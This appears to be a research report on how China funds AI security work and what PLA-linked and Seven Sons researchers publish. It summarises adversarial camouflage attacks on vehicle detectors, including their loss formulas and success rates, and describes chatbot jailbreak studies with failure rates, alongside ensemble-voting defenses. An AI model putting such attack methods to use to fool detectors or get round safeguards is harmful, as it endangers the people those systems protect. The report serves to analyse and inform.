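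Other security topics on the list concern ordinary computing. One offers 6.5 million yuan to protect military computers' operating systems from tampering. Another offers 5.1 million yuan for a tool that finds security flaws in processors, and the winner must discover at least ten undisclosed flaws in open-source or Chinese chips. The stated aim is to make Chinese chips safer, although the winner could also exploit the flaws. The word "robustness" appears in a topic on a headset that should understand spoken commands in noise of up to 120 decibels. None of the 66 topics concerns adversarial examples, data poisoning or backdoors in models. This is weak evidence about pre-research as a whole, because the list covers one field and leaves out everything secret.

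A smaller fund for basic research on equipment, whose project numbers begin with 6140, has covered work more closely related to deception. In 2018 it offered up to 500,000 yuan for each of three projects to reconstruct an enemy's combat network from battlefield data, even when some of the data was false or missing.

### SASTIND's program

SASTIND runs its basic defense research program for the defense industry, so the program covers many fields. Its 2018 call for proposals, *国防科技工业强基工程基础研究与前沿技术项目指南（2018年）*, lists 17 key tasks and 24 exploratory directions, on topics from batteries to bionic materials. Each key task was worth 3 to 5 million yuan and had to produce something usable, such as a prototype or a software system. Exploratory projects were worth 1 to 3 million yuan each, and theoretical results were enough. Universities with officially approved defense disciplines could also propose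 their own topics, for up to 1 million yuan.

The security theme includes "intelligent mining of firmware vulnerabilities" (固件漏洞智能挖掘技术), in which AI would search for flaws in the software built into devices. It also includes software to help decide which electronic documents to classify or declassify. Both use AI as a security tool and do not address how to secure the AI itself.

Two other topics are closer to controllable autonomy: "intelligent reasoning and decision-making" in virtual battlefields, and a control method for "human–machine hybrid intelligence" (人机混合智能交互控制方法). The second could cover ways for a person to override a machine, but it is part of a theme on brain–machine technology and exoskeletons, so it may just as easily be about making exoskeletons more comfortable.

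Papers from this program usually have grant numbers beginning with JCKY, for *jichu keyan* ("basic research"). The code is two letters different from the CMC's JCJQ, and a reader who confuses them will attribute a civilian agency's grant to the military command.

### Laboratories with money to give

A Chinese key laboratory often has an open fund that pays outside researchers to work on the laboratory's problems. This lets a professor join a defense project without changing employers. The grants are small. In its 2025 call, the National-Level Key Laboratory of Swarm Coordination and Autonomy (群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室) offered at most 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) per topic.

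One of its topics is protecting the data that unmanned ground vehicles share while an enemy is jamming them and trying to steal or alter it. The proposed system would use blockchain, a shared record that is hard to change, and encryption that lets only machines with the right attributes read a message. A vehicle joining the group would have to prove that it belonged, and the system would monitor machines for unusual behavior.

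Forged reports are a security problem for AI, because a vehicle that acts on one can fail as badly as a vehicle whose camera has been fooled. But the blockchain protects a report only after a machine has made it, so if a painted pattern causes a vehicle's camera to miss a truck, the blockchain will store the mistaken report unchanged.

The winner must publish two papers in indexed journals or conference proceedings and hand over a prototype with its source code. Open funds like this one are therefore a plausible source of English-language papers that acknowledge defense funding.

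The laboratory's name also shows why the money is hard to trace. China long had a separate class of "defense science and technology key laboratories" (国防科技重点实验室), whose names made the defense connection obvious. Since about 2022 the government has been reorganizing its state key laboratories, merging some and renaming others as "national key laboratories". The swarm laboratory's name doesn't mention defense, although the first topic in its call concerns "integrated electromagnetic combat". No public list seems to match the old defense laboratories to their successors, so searching papers for the old names will probably miss some recent funding.

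### Defense money in civilian funds

The National Natural Science Foundation of China is a civilian funder, but companies and other bodies can pay into joint funds that it manages. The foundation's *关于发布国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金2019年度项目指南的通告* (2019) announced a joint fund with three state-owned companies. The defense electronics group CETC contributed 80 million yuan that year, about $12 million. Two oil companies contributed another 118 million yuan, and the foundation added 49.5 million. The joint fund follows the foundation's rules and counts as part of it, so a researcher can correctly acknowledge a grant as the foundation's even when a defense company helped pay for it.

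Joint-fund grants usually have numbers beginning with U. The letter alone does not identify the partner, which may be an oil company or a province.

The foundation has a joint fund, better known as NSAF, with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons. The academy's role makes the fund a defense source even when the research is basic physics. Whether the fund pays for AI security research has to be checked in the acknowledgments of individual papers.

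The Ye Qisun fund, a more recent program, is harder to classify. It offers an average of 2.6 million yuan over four years for research that serves "industrial" technology, according to the foundation's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金“叶企孙”科学基金项目指南的通告* (2026). The fund's first two topics are dangerous vibration in the control surfaces of high-speed aircraft and tiny navigation sensors that can survive violent shocks. Both have obvious military uses, though neither is about AI security.

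National technology projects mix civilian and military aims more openly. The goals in the AI project office's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* include wider use of AI in the economy, society and national defense, along with a system of AI laws and ethical rules. But the research requested in the guide includes AI agents that form scientific hypotheses and design experiments, so a grant from this project should not count as defense funding merely because the preamble mentions defense.

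### The security ministries

State-security and police funding for AI security is largely unconfirmed. Cheung's testimony lists the Ministry of State Security among eight bodies that disclosed no science spending for 2011. The list does not include the Ministry of Public Security. Cheung thinks the PLA and SASTIND accounted for most of the undisclosed money, so the Ministry of State Security's share may have been small, but these figures are not enough to calculate it.

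The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (中国信息安全测评中心) tests products for security flaws, and Western analysts generally regard it as part of the Ministry of State Security. It is therefore plausible that the center has a grant program for research on attacking AI models, but confirming this would require a published call for proposals or a paper that acknowledges the program.

A national cybersecurity project does cover police systems. One topic in its undated call, *国家网络空间安全国家科技重大专项第三批项目申报指南（公开类）*, is how to keep the information systems of the power and police sectors running through a "state-level" cyberattack. Researchers would build decoy software agents to distract attackers, identify an attacker's actions with at least 95% accuracy, and restore more than 10 terabytes of data within 30 minutes. The police would benefit from this use of AI to defend a network, but the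 topic does not show that their ministry pays for the work.

### From the call to a published paper

SASTIND's 2018 call describes much of the grant process. It publicly names the "intelligent recognition and tracking" of targets in complicated scenes as one of its exploratory directions. For the larger key tasks, SASTIND withheld the full technical requirements, and private firms had to request them through official channels.

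The professor meets SASTIND's requirement of at least an associate-level title, but must also be on the university's permanent staff and have no other project from the program in 2019. The university could bring in one other organization. Private firms, and apparently other organizations outside the defense industry, could lead a project only with a defense-industry partner that might use the result. This gives a defense company an early say in what a newcomer studies.

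The application then goes to the government department responsible for the project, which does much of the selecting. SASTIND told departments to limit the number and total cost of their proposals, and to put forward only one lead organization for each key task. It also warned them that the quality of their proposals would affect their budgets for the following year, so they had good reason to drop weak or unusual proposals before SASTIND saw them. The call does not describe how SASTIND made its final choice.

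Secrecy rules apply from the application stage. The Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA), one of the Seven Sons, has a small internal fund for promising defense researchers. NUAA's *关于申报2024年度基本科研业务费项目的通知* (2024) required applicants to this fund to deliver their proposals on a disc and on paper, while applicants to its other internal funds uploaded theirs. No application was allowed to contain state secrets, so the separate route was a precaution and does not show that the projects were classified.

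If the professor wins, the grant lasts two to three years. Whether it leads to a paper depends partly on what the funder asked for. All 66 topics in the 2022 pre-research list have the secrecy level "open". The processor-flaw topic includes papers and patents among its expected results, but the topics on secure computation and military operating systems mention prototypes and source code but no papers. An open topic can therefore produce work that outsiders never see.

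Before submitting a paper, the professor would normally need the university to check it for secrets. SASTIND required applicants to follow its secrecy rules but did not explain in the call how clearance works. The call therefore does not show how often a check removes a detail, such as the type of drone in an experiment, or stops a paper altogether.

The paper's acknowledgment should then name the program and the grant number. A funder may be listed first because its rules require it, even if another paid far more. For example, under NUAA's *关于申报2020年度基本科研业务费项目的通知*, young researchers in civilian fields could receive 100,000 yuan each, and those who did not go on to win a National Natural Science Foundation grant had to publish at least one paper with the university's grant number listed first.

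### Reforms and purges

The organizations in charge of these programs have changed repeatedly. In 2016 Xi Jinping's military reforms turned the General Armament Department into the CMC's Equipment Development Department. In 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which is separate from the CMC's similarly named commission. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, sees the new body as a return to the centralized, Party-led management of the Cold War. He also describes a policy of "national strategic integration", which he considers broader and more ambitious than military-civil fusion. If he is right, civilian and defense funds will probably become harder to tell apart.

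Corruption investigations have reached two former heads of the Equipment Development Department. In 2024, the Party expelled Li Shangfu over bribery. He had run the department from 2017 to 2022 and then became defense minister. In January 2026, the defense ministry announced an investigation of CMC vice chairman Zhang Youxia, who had run the department before Li.

Officials who fear being investigated might take longer over grants or avoid unusual projects, but this is a guess. There is no public evidence that either man's fall delayed, canceled or redirected an AI security grant. Civilian-run funding continued, and the National Natural Science Foundation issued its Ye Qisun call on February 13, 2026, less than two months after the announcement about Zhang. But the foundation does not report to the CMC, so the timing of its call is weak evidence about the military's own programs.

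## What do the military's own researchers publish on attacks against AI?

PLA researchers publish attacks on AI systems as well as defenses for them. A group at the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) has worked on hiding vehicles from cameras, and researchers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) have studied how to bypass chatbot safeguards. The best-developed defensive idea, from the PLA Information Engineering University and an associated research center in Zhengzhou, is to have several different models check one another. The evidence that this is military research is each author's listed affiliation, not a named defense grant or contract.

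The AMS papers come from its Defense Innovation Institute, which overlaps with NUDT. Three of the seven AMS authors on the group's vehicle-camouflage paper gave NUDT email addresses. The NUDT researcher on the group's survey of physical attacks belongs to the College of Aerospace Science and Engineering, so at least some of this work involves aerospace engineers.

### Hiding a car from every side

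An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. Many attacks on detectors use a printed patch on one flat part of a car, which stops working when the camera moves to the other side of the car or something blocks the view. *FCA: Full-coverage Camouflage Attack* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) instead covers the car's whole body with camouflage, except for the glass, tires and lights. The paper lists the first author at Zhejiang University and the other seven at the Defense Innovation Institute.

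In general form, the attacker looks for the pattern T that does the most damage on average:

maximize, over T, the average of L(f(R(T, c)), y) across many views c

Here c is a camera position in a particular scene, and R is a graphics program that draws the painted car as it would appear from that position. The symbols f, y and L mean the same as in the digital attack. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pattern in whatever direction raises the loss. This attack has no small budget e, because a painted pattern doesn't have to be invisible.

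Suppose a detector reports a car whenever its confidence is above 0.5, and it gives a car with no pattern on it 0.9 from the front, side and rear. One pattern lowers the side view to 0.1 but leaves the other two at 0.9, for an average of 0.63. Another lowers all three to 0.4, which hides the car from every direction. If the loss rises as average confidence falls, the attacker prefers the second pattern. But an attacker who considers only the average may end up with a third pattern that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Its average is lower, at 0.33, but the detector would still report the car from behind.

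Wang and colleagues, from a military academy, built their pattern in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, reusing images from an earlier attack by a group at Beihang University. They used 12,500 images to build the pattern and 3,000 to test it. They optimized it against one detector, YOLO-V3, and then tried it on four others, so every result below depends on how well the pattern transfers to detectors it wasn't optimized against. They also printed the pattern, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone. They said they used a toy car because of limited funds and conditions.

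The figures are the share of images in which the detector correctly found the car:

| Detector | Simulated car, plain | Simulated car, camouflaged | Toy car, plain | Toy car, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V5 | 92% | 32% | 100% | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86% | 34% | 89% | 24% |
| SSD | 82% | 29% | 78% | 29% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89% | 31% | 97% | 29% |

The pattern worked on all four detectors, although YOLO-V5 still detected the toy car in almost two-thirds of the photographs. In a further simulated test on YOLO-V5, the camouflage fooled the detector nearly every time at the shortest range and in 69% to 92% of cases at a middle range, depending on the direction of the camera.

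Wang and colleagues wrote that they chose a car because vehicle surveillance is common in daily life. The paper includes no military vehicles. In their acknowledgments, they name the National Natural Science Foundation and a Hunan provincial program for postgraduates.

### How the camouflage has aged

Other researchers now use FCA as a standard comparison for new attacks, which easily outperform it. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested FCA on YOLOv3, the detector it was designed to fool. They scored detection from 0 to 100, combining how many cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A plain car scored 90.2 on average, a car with the FCA pattern 52.6, and a car with their own pattern 2.2.

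The average combines very different results from different camera angles. When the camera was level with the car, FCA lowered the score only from 97.6 to 93.4. With the camera 60 degrees above, it lowered the score from 45.3 to 3.3. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to uncovered parts such as the tires, which make the car recognizable from the side but are mostly out of sight from above.

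The test gives little idea of how FCA would do against a military drone, which sees cars from above and would presumably carry a detector trained on aerial images. The detector in the test was trained mostly on everyday photographs. It was already bad at recognizing cars from above, where even the plain car scored only 45.3.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, tested attacks in six kinds of weather, at four distances and from camera angles up to directly overhead. On a similar score running from 0 to 1, the average across six detectors was 0.61 for a plain car, 0.48 with FCA and 0.07 with their new method. Against YOLO-V3 itself, FCA lowered the score only from 0.53 to 0.50. The researchers blame the weakness of older methods partly on crude simulation and also on optimizing the average, which leaves some views where the attack fails, as in the example with three camera directions.

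Newer detectors are harder to fool. FCA lowered the score of DINO, a more recent vision model, only from 0.90 to 0.89, and even the method by Lou and colleagues lowered it only to 0.74. A pattern that makes an older detector miss almost everything may therefore do little against a modern one.

Both re-tests come from people promoting a rival attack, and the two papers share three authors, so they are not fully independent. Most of the authors work at Sun Yat-sen University, a civilian institution. Still, both sets of results indicate that FCA is no longer a strong attack.

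### What the survey recommends

Four of the eight researchers who wrote FCA also worked on the survey of 69 physical-attack papers. Wang and colleagues divide the attacks into patches, camouflage over a whole surface, and light from projectors or lasers. Light-based attacks leave no trace on the target but work poorly in bright surroundings.

Some of the attacks they review are of fairly direct military interest. A patch designed to defeat a detector trained on aerial images reduced the detector's performance by 47%. Specially patterned clothing reduced the performance of a thermal-camera detector by 64.6%. Armies rely heavily on thermal cameras because they work in the dark, and ordinary painted camouflage does little to hide body heat.

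Wang and colleagues are quite critical of how researchers test such attacks, including their own group's methods. They describe experiments on small model cars as "far away from a realistic attack". They also complain that most experimenters photograph a stationary object from a few chosen positions, whereas a real target moves through the camera's view and changes apparent size. The field has no shared test set, so a reader usually cannot tell which of two published attacks is better. The group suggests building a common test in a simulator, where everyone can repeat the same weather and lighting.

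Most of their advice for future research is about making attacks stronger. They call for patterns that work without access to the target model, transfer better to unknown models, and look less odd to people, since many successful patterns are conspicuous. A soldier would probably notice a truck covered in bright abstract shapes even if a drone's software failed to detect it.

The survey's discussion of future work covers defense much less. Wang and colleagues call adversarial attacks a "double-blade sword" and mention two beneficial uses: adversarial training, and patterns that help a model keep working in difficult conditions. Adversarial training helps most when the training examples resemble later attacks, so a detector trained on the FCA pattern might remain vulnerable to newer patterns.

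### Endogenous security: several models and a vote

The Zhengzhou researchers take their main idea from Wu Jiangxing, an engineer long associated with the PLA Information Engineering University and the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological Research Center (NDSC) in the same city. In *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, Wu (2022) argues that nobody can remove every flaw and backdoor from a complex system, and that designers should therefore arrange its parts so that it keeps working when some of them fail. "Endogenous" means that the protection comes from the structure of the system itself rather than from a firewall or virus scanner added later.

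Wu's design, called "dynamic heterogeneous redundancy", sends the same input to several components that do the same job in different ways. An arbiter compares their answers and usually picks the majority answer. If one component disagrees, a scheduler can reset it or replace it with another from a pool. The scheduler may also change the components occasionally when nothing seems wrong, so that an attacker who has studied the system finds different components the next time.

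Suppose that three image-recognition models are each wrong 10% of the time, and that wrong models give the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. A majority vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, less than a third as often as a single model.

If the models always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so adding two models doesn't help. The actual error rate is probably somewhere in between. For example, if 3% of inputs fool all three models and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 4.4% of the time. Voting can even increase the error rate. If each of the three pairs of models fails together on a different 5% of inputs, each model is wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time.

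It is reasonable to hope that ordinary software components will fail independently, because a programming mistake in one company's router is unlikely to appear in the same place in another company's separately designed router. In *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026), researchers from a civilian university and an institute of the defense electronics group CETC review this wider use. They report that industrial network devices built on Wu's principles withstood more than 950,000 attacks from 40 teams in a 2020 test without interrupting service. They also acknowledge that the design depends on components failing independently, and that a shared design flaw or supplier can break that assumption. The arbiter is another weak point, since an attacker who controls it can determine the result.

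Independent errors are harder to achieve with neural networks, because models with different designs often learn from similar data and pick up similar features. This is one reason adversarial examples transfer between models. In the FCA tests, a pattern built against one detector made four others miss the simulated car, or mistake it for something else, in roughly two-thirds of images or more. Majority voting helps only when each model is right more often than it is wrong. If three such detectors each failed 68% of the time, their majority would fail 76% of the time, even if their errors were independent.

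Wu's supporters reply to this in *Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security* (2024), by researchers from NDSC, the PLA Information Engineering University, Fudan University and other institutions. They accept that one disturbance can fool several different models, but they expect the models to make different mistakes. If one model takes an altered picture of a truck for a bus and another takes it for a boat, neither wrong answer wins a majority, and the arbiter at least detects the disagreement.

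Endogenous security works well when there are many possible wrong answers. It is much weaker against the kind of attack the AMS group studies, where the attacker only wants to hide something. Every detector that misses a vehicle gives the same wrong answer, that nothing is there.

The same researchers also try to make the models more different from one another. They trained one type of network on differently processed versions of about 10,000 images in five categories, some emphasizing edges and others textures. An attack that pushed one model's accuracy below 1% could leave others more than 90% accurate. This is encouraging, but the attack targeted only one of the models, and telling five categories apart is easy.

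In a harder test, they attacked three models together as a single system. Accuracy fell considerably, though their method did better than two earlier ways of combining models when the attacker refined the attack step by step. They concede that the same adversarial example can still fool models with different structures, and that how to make models differ enough needs more research.

A test outside China had a similarly mixed result. In *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (2020), three models that detect intrusions into computer networks voted on each piece of traffic. The vote reduced the success rate of nine types of disguised attack to almost zero, but a small set of inputs fooled all three models at once. Such inputs would seldom come up in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for them and reuse them.

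Some defenses vary the models they use to make it harder for an attacker to find inputs that fool them. In *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the defender randomly changes the combination of models for each request, so the attacker cannot compute one fixed gradient. *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) uses estimates of each model's uncertainty to decide which ones to rely on. The idea also appears outside China. In *A Research Agenda* (2019), Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, recommended models that change each time they run, because an attacker who finds one input that fools a fixed model can keep submitting it and get the same mistake every time. He presented this as a research direction, not a finished security measure.

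Even with random changes, the models can still share weaknesses. An attacker who can guess roughly which models are in the pool can look for an input that fools most of them, averaging over models as FCA averages over camera positions. The defender therefore needs models that rely on different features but still do the job well. Running several of them on every image also takes more computing power, which is scarce on a small drone.

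### Language models

The military's researchers have published less on attacks against language models. The clearest recent example comes from NUDT. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attack that got chatbots to break their safety rules on 90% of test requests, averaged over seven models. The best earlier method they tested succeeded on 73%. All but one of the 12 authors gave NUDT email addresses.

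The seven models included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to how current models would perform. Wang and colleagues also found that existing defenses gave limited protection against their attack. Although the attack is the paper's main product, they justify the work as a way to find weaknesses and help develop better safeguards.

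This research is closer to the concerns of civilian AI companies than camouflage is, but it tests protections against human misuse, not whether a model has unwanted aims of its own.

*On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (2023), by researchers at NDSC and Fudan, covers the risks that AI, including language models, poses to how people form their beliefs, rather than risks to the models themselves. Recent English-language papers from AMS or the PLA Information Engineering University on attacking chatbots or AI agents are hard to find. The two institutions may be publishing on these subjects in Chinese or working on them in secret, or they may have left them to others.

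### Attack or defense?

The survey's call for more transferable attacks fits offensive use a little better than defensive use. Someone trying to fool an enemy's drone needs an attack that works on an unknown model, while people testing their own detector have little need for one. Wang and colleagues also say in the abstract that their review can help with "developing stronger physical adversarial attacks".

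This evidence is only suggestive, because a careful defender also wants to know what an outsider could do without access to the model. Civilian researchers study whether attacks transfer between models for that reason, and both groups that re-tested FCA measured how well their patterns worked on unfamiliar detectors.

The words "attack" and "defense" can also mislead, because computer scientists and soldiers use them differently. Painting a truck so that an enemy drone fails to detect it is an attack on the drone's software, but to the people in the truck it is camouflage, which armies have always considered protection. The same pattern could hide a vehicle advancing to start a battle or retreating from one. Even if the AMS group had a purely military purpose, FCA would not be clearly offensive or defensive.

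Voting systems are easier to classify as defense because they are meant to keep one's own network or model working. They too have military uses beyond protection, because a weapon is more effective when its sensors are harder to fool.

FCA is unlikely to be an operational camouflage scheme. Wang and colleagues promised to release its code, and the owner of a detector can test or retrain it against a published attack. A military that planned to paint its trucks with a particular pattern would therefore have good reason to keep that pattern secret.

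But publishing one pattern gives away less than it seems, because the same method can produce new patterns for other vehicles and detectors, and its developers keep the experience they gained. They could repeat the work in private on full-size military vehicles, using a detector trained on drone footage. It is not publicly known whether the AMS group has done so.

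## What do the Seven Sons universities contribute?

The Seven Sons of National Defense supply engineers to the arms industry, win PLA contracts and publish much ordinary science. The best public evidence of their work on AI security comes from Beihang University in Beijing, where two groups study how to fool vision models and get around chatbot safeguards, and test whether robots will carry out dangerous orders. Their published examples are nearly all civilian, and so is the funding the two group leaders list.

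### Defense universities under a civilian ministry

Murphy (2024), in *The Seven Sons of National Defense*, describes close ties between the seven universities and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which funds them, helps appoint their presidents and Party secretaries, and sends officials to some of their meetings. The ministry regulates telecommunications and software and also oversees the defense industry, so its universities serve both civilian and military purposes.

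This arrangement dates from the years after 1949, when China copied the Soviet practice of giving ministries their own universities. In 1961 a defense-technology commission took charge of the original seven, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which later left the group. In 1999 the government took most universities away from ministries other than education, but the Seven Sons stayed under defense management until the present ministry took over in 2008. Some English-language accounts say that SASTIND runs them. Murphy found almost no support for this in Chinese sources, though SASTIND said in 2016 that it concentrated its support for higher education on these seven "military engineering universities".

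Several of the Seven Sons specialize in military subjects. Harbin Engineering University has ties to the navy and publishes heavily on marine engineering. According to McFaul and colleagues, Nanjing University of Science and Technology is a center for research on weapons and intelligent ammunition, and Northwestern Polytechnical University hosts a national research center for drones. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* ranks Beihang among the world's top ten institutions in several critical technologies, including drones. Harbin Institute of Technology holds top-secret security credentials, according to ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, while Peking University, a civilian institution, holds them at the lower "secret" level.

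Northwestern Polytechnical won 33 of the Seven Sons' 114 AI-related PLA contracts, including one worth about $167,000 for a decision-control system that combines people and machines. Harbin Engineering won another to develop a model for replanning the missions of underwater drone swarms. This is applied military work, but none of the Seven Sons contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe is clearly about attacking or protecting an AI model.

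The universities' ordinary research is much larger. Murphy found more than 35,000 English-language science and engineering papers written entirely by Beihang authors over about a decade. Electrical engineering and materials science are the most common fields at most of the seven. Between about 10% and 24% of each university's papers had a foreign co-author, most often an American. Murphy therefore advises foreign universities to look at the particular project, person and field before deciding whether to collaborate.

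### Attacks that people overlook

Xianglong Liu (2021), a computer scientist at Beihang, gave a lecture that explains how attacks on real objects differ from attacks on image files. A sticker on a road sign is easy to see anyway, so a small budget, e, makes less sense. In Liu's definition, the attacker looks for a change d for which:

f(x + d) ≠ y, with x + d in H

Here H is the set of things that a person would accept as normal. A sign covered in scrawls can belong to H, even though the change is large, because people are used to graffiti. The drawback is that nobody has an exact formula for H, since it depends on what people expect to see in a particular place.

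The lecture includes photographs of defaced traffic signs in Rome, which helped to inspire one of the group's attacks, PS-GAN. This attack trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns an ordinary patch into an adversarial one, and a discriminator tries to tell images with the new patch from clean ones. The generator tries to reduce the sum of three losses:

L_GAN + α · L_patch + β · L_adv

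L_GAN falls when the generator fools the discriminator. L_patch measures how much the new patch differs from the ordinary one, and L_adv falls when the sign classifier does worse. The attacker chooses the weights α and β. When the group printed its patches, stuck them on a real traffic sign and photographed it, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 17.2%.

Liu's group also tried patches on shop goods, which often carry stickers and tags anyway, and used them to attack the shopping apps Taobao and JD. These attacks demonstrate the problem well because the apps were commercial products that the group had not built.

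*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021) applied a similar idea to camouflage for cars. It starts from the premise that a pattern has to work on both a model and a person, which respond to different features.

To mislead the model, the attack uses an attention map, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to the model's answer. When the car has no camouflage, most of the attention falls on the car. The attacker adjusts the camouflage to weaken that attention, so that the model relies more on the road or the background. Different models tend to look at similar parts of a car, so a pattern that draws attention away from the car in one model is more likely to do so in another. Many earlier attacks only raised one model's loss, so they could exploit a quirk that no other model shared.

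For the person, the attacker starts from a picture that would not look out of place on a car and tries to keep it recognizable. People quickly notice strange distortions, but they may ignore a decal. In simplified form, the attack does this:

minimize A + λ · V

A is the model's attention on the car, V is how much the pattern visibly differs from the starting picture, and λ sets how much appearance matters.

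Suppose one pattern has A at 0.2 but looks very odd, with V at 0.9, while another has A at 0.4 and V at 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the totals (A + λV) are 0.29 and 0.43, so the attacker chooses the first pattern. If λ is 1, the totals are 1.1 and 0.7, so the attacker chooses the second, which is a weaker attack but looks more natural.

The researchers tested the camouflage on image classifiers and object detectors, first with simulated cars and then with a toy car, and reported better results than earlier attacks. They also asked 106 people how natural the patterns looked. This is better evidence than the researchers' own opinion, but looking at pictures in a survey is different from guarding a checkpoint. What looks natural also depends on the setting, so a decal that suits a city car would stand out on an army truck.

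An army would still have reason to want a pattern that soldiers also overlook. The lecture lists the attack under surveillance systems, alongside other attacks on face recognition and self-driving cars. It also cites a DARPA project on defending AI against deception, but as an example of international interest in the subject.

The FCA group, which is at a military laboratory, reused the Beihang images. Published data can evidently help the PLA without a contract, a grant or a joint project, even if it comes from a university with no defense ties.

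Liu's group has since tried to measure naturalness more carefully. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), from Beihang, Tsinghua and other institutions, worked on a benchmark for it and surveyed how earlier researchers had judged whether their attacks looked natural. Without a shared measure, anyone can call a pattern inconspicuous. Wang, Liu and colleagues, from Beihang, Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing and a university in Henan, also extended the group's camouflage method in *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression*.

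### Testing chatbots against Chinese rules

By 2025 the group was also testing language models. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases based on China's TC260 standard for generative AI and ran them in Chinese and English on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers came from Beihang, the security company 360, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

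DeepSeek-V3 is a standard chatbot model. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. This table gives the share of responses that the evaluators judged unsafe when they made no attempt to get around the models' safeguards:

| Category | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
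| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Infringing people's rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 9.3% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 62.2% |

The researchers emphasize that the models failed 21.7 percentage points more often in English. Nearly all of that gap comes from R1, which did about 40 points worse in English, while V3 did less than 4 points worse. On commercial misconduct, V3 was slightly safer in English.

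"Unsafe" here follows the Chinese standard. Its "core socialist values" category covers promoting terrorism and violence, which most countries would also want a chatbot to avoid, along with subverting the regime and dividing the state. A high score in that row therefore combines dangerous content with political speech that would be legal elsewhere. The standard's fifth category, on services with high security needs, went unscored because judging it takes expert knowledge.

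Ying and colleagues then added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. V3 failed 95% to 100% of the time in many categories. R1 did slightly better, typically failing 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, failed only 1.9% of the time on average, so such high failure rates were avoidable.

The researchers suspect that R1's visible reasoning makes it easier to exploit. This may partly explain why R1 did worse than V3 on the ordinary questions, but V3, which shows no such reasoning, did worse under jailbreaks. The two models were also trained differently, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of showing the reasoning.

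Another weakness is that language models did much of the grading. One of the two that graded text was Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the model with the best average score on the ordinary questions, 3.6%, was Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Hunyuan was only slightly behind, at 3.9%, so even a small bias toward a related model could have changed the order. People checked a sample of these answers and all of the two DeepSeek models' answers to the jailbreaks.

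The group found another problem when it tested DeepSeek-VL2, which accepts images. The model often responded to harmful requests with repeated words or symbols, and the automatic grader counted this gibberish as safe, so a model can get a good safety score by failing to understand the question. DeepSeek's image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, was easier to assess. It produced unsafe images for 43.7% of 671 prompts, compared with 39.9% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a Western rival. For sexual content, the rates were 74% and 47%.

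All these models are now outdated, so the figures are of little use for choosing a chatbot today. The tests are still a clear example of a "defense university" helping to find faults in a leading Chinese company's products and publishing the results.

Xingxing Wei leads another Beihang group that works on trustworthy computer vision. Wei worked at Alibaba and Tsinghua before joining Beihang in 2019, and much of Wei's earlier funded research aimed to make video-analysis models robust. Attackers have more options with video than with a single photograph because they can spread a change over many frames.

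Wei's group has also moved on to models that handle both text and images. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency* (Zhao, Duan et al., 2025) reports an attack that worked on open models and on commercial ones such as GPT-4o. In a preliminary test with text, the harmfulness of one open model's responses rose from 1.65 to 3.38 on a five-point scale. The researchers kept the highest score from three attempts, so the increase is probably somewhat larger than a single attempt would show. Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, so this was only partly university research.

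### Robots that receive dangerous orders

An embodied agent, which is a model controlling a real or simulated robot, can act on a harmful instruction, whereas a chatbot can only produce text. *AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for how such agents respond to hazardous instructions and tests five models.

A newer version, *AGENTSAFE* (2026), covers nine models from American and Chinese companies, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Hunyuan-Vision. In the standard setup, each model writes a thought and then a plan for the robot. The researchers also tested GPT-4o in two other agent structures to see whether the structure around a model affects its safety.

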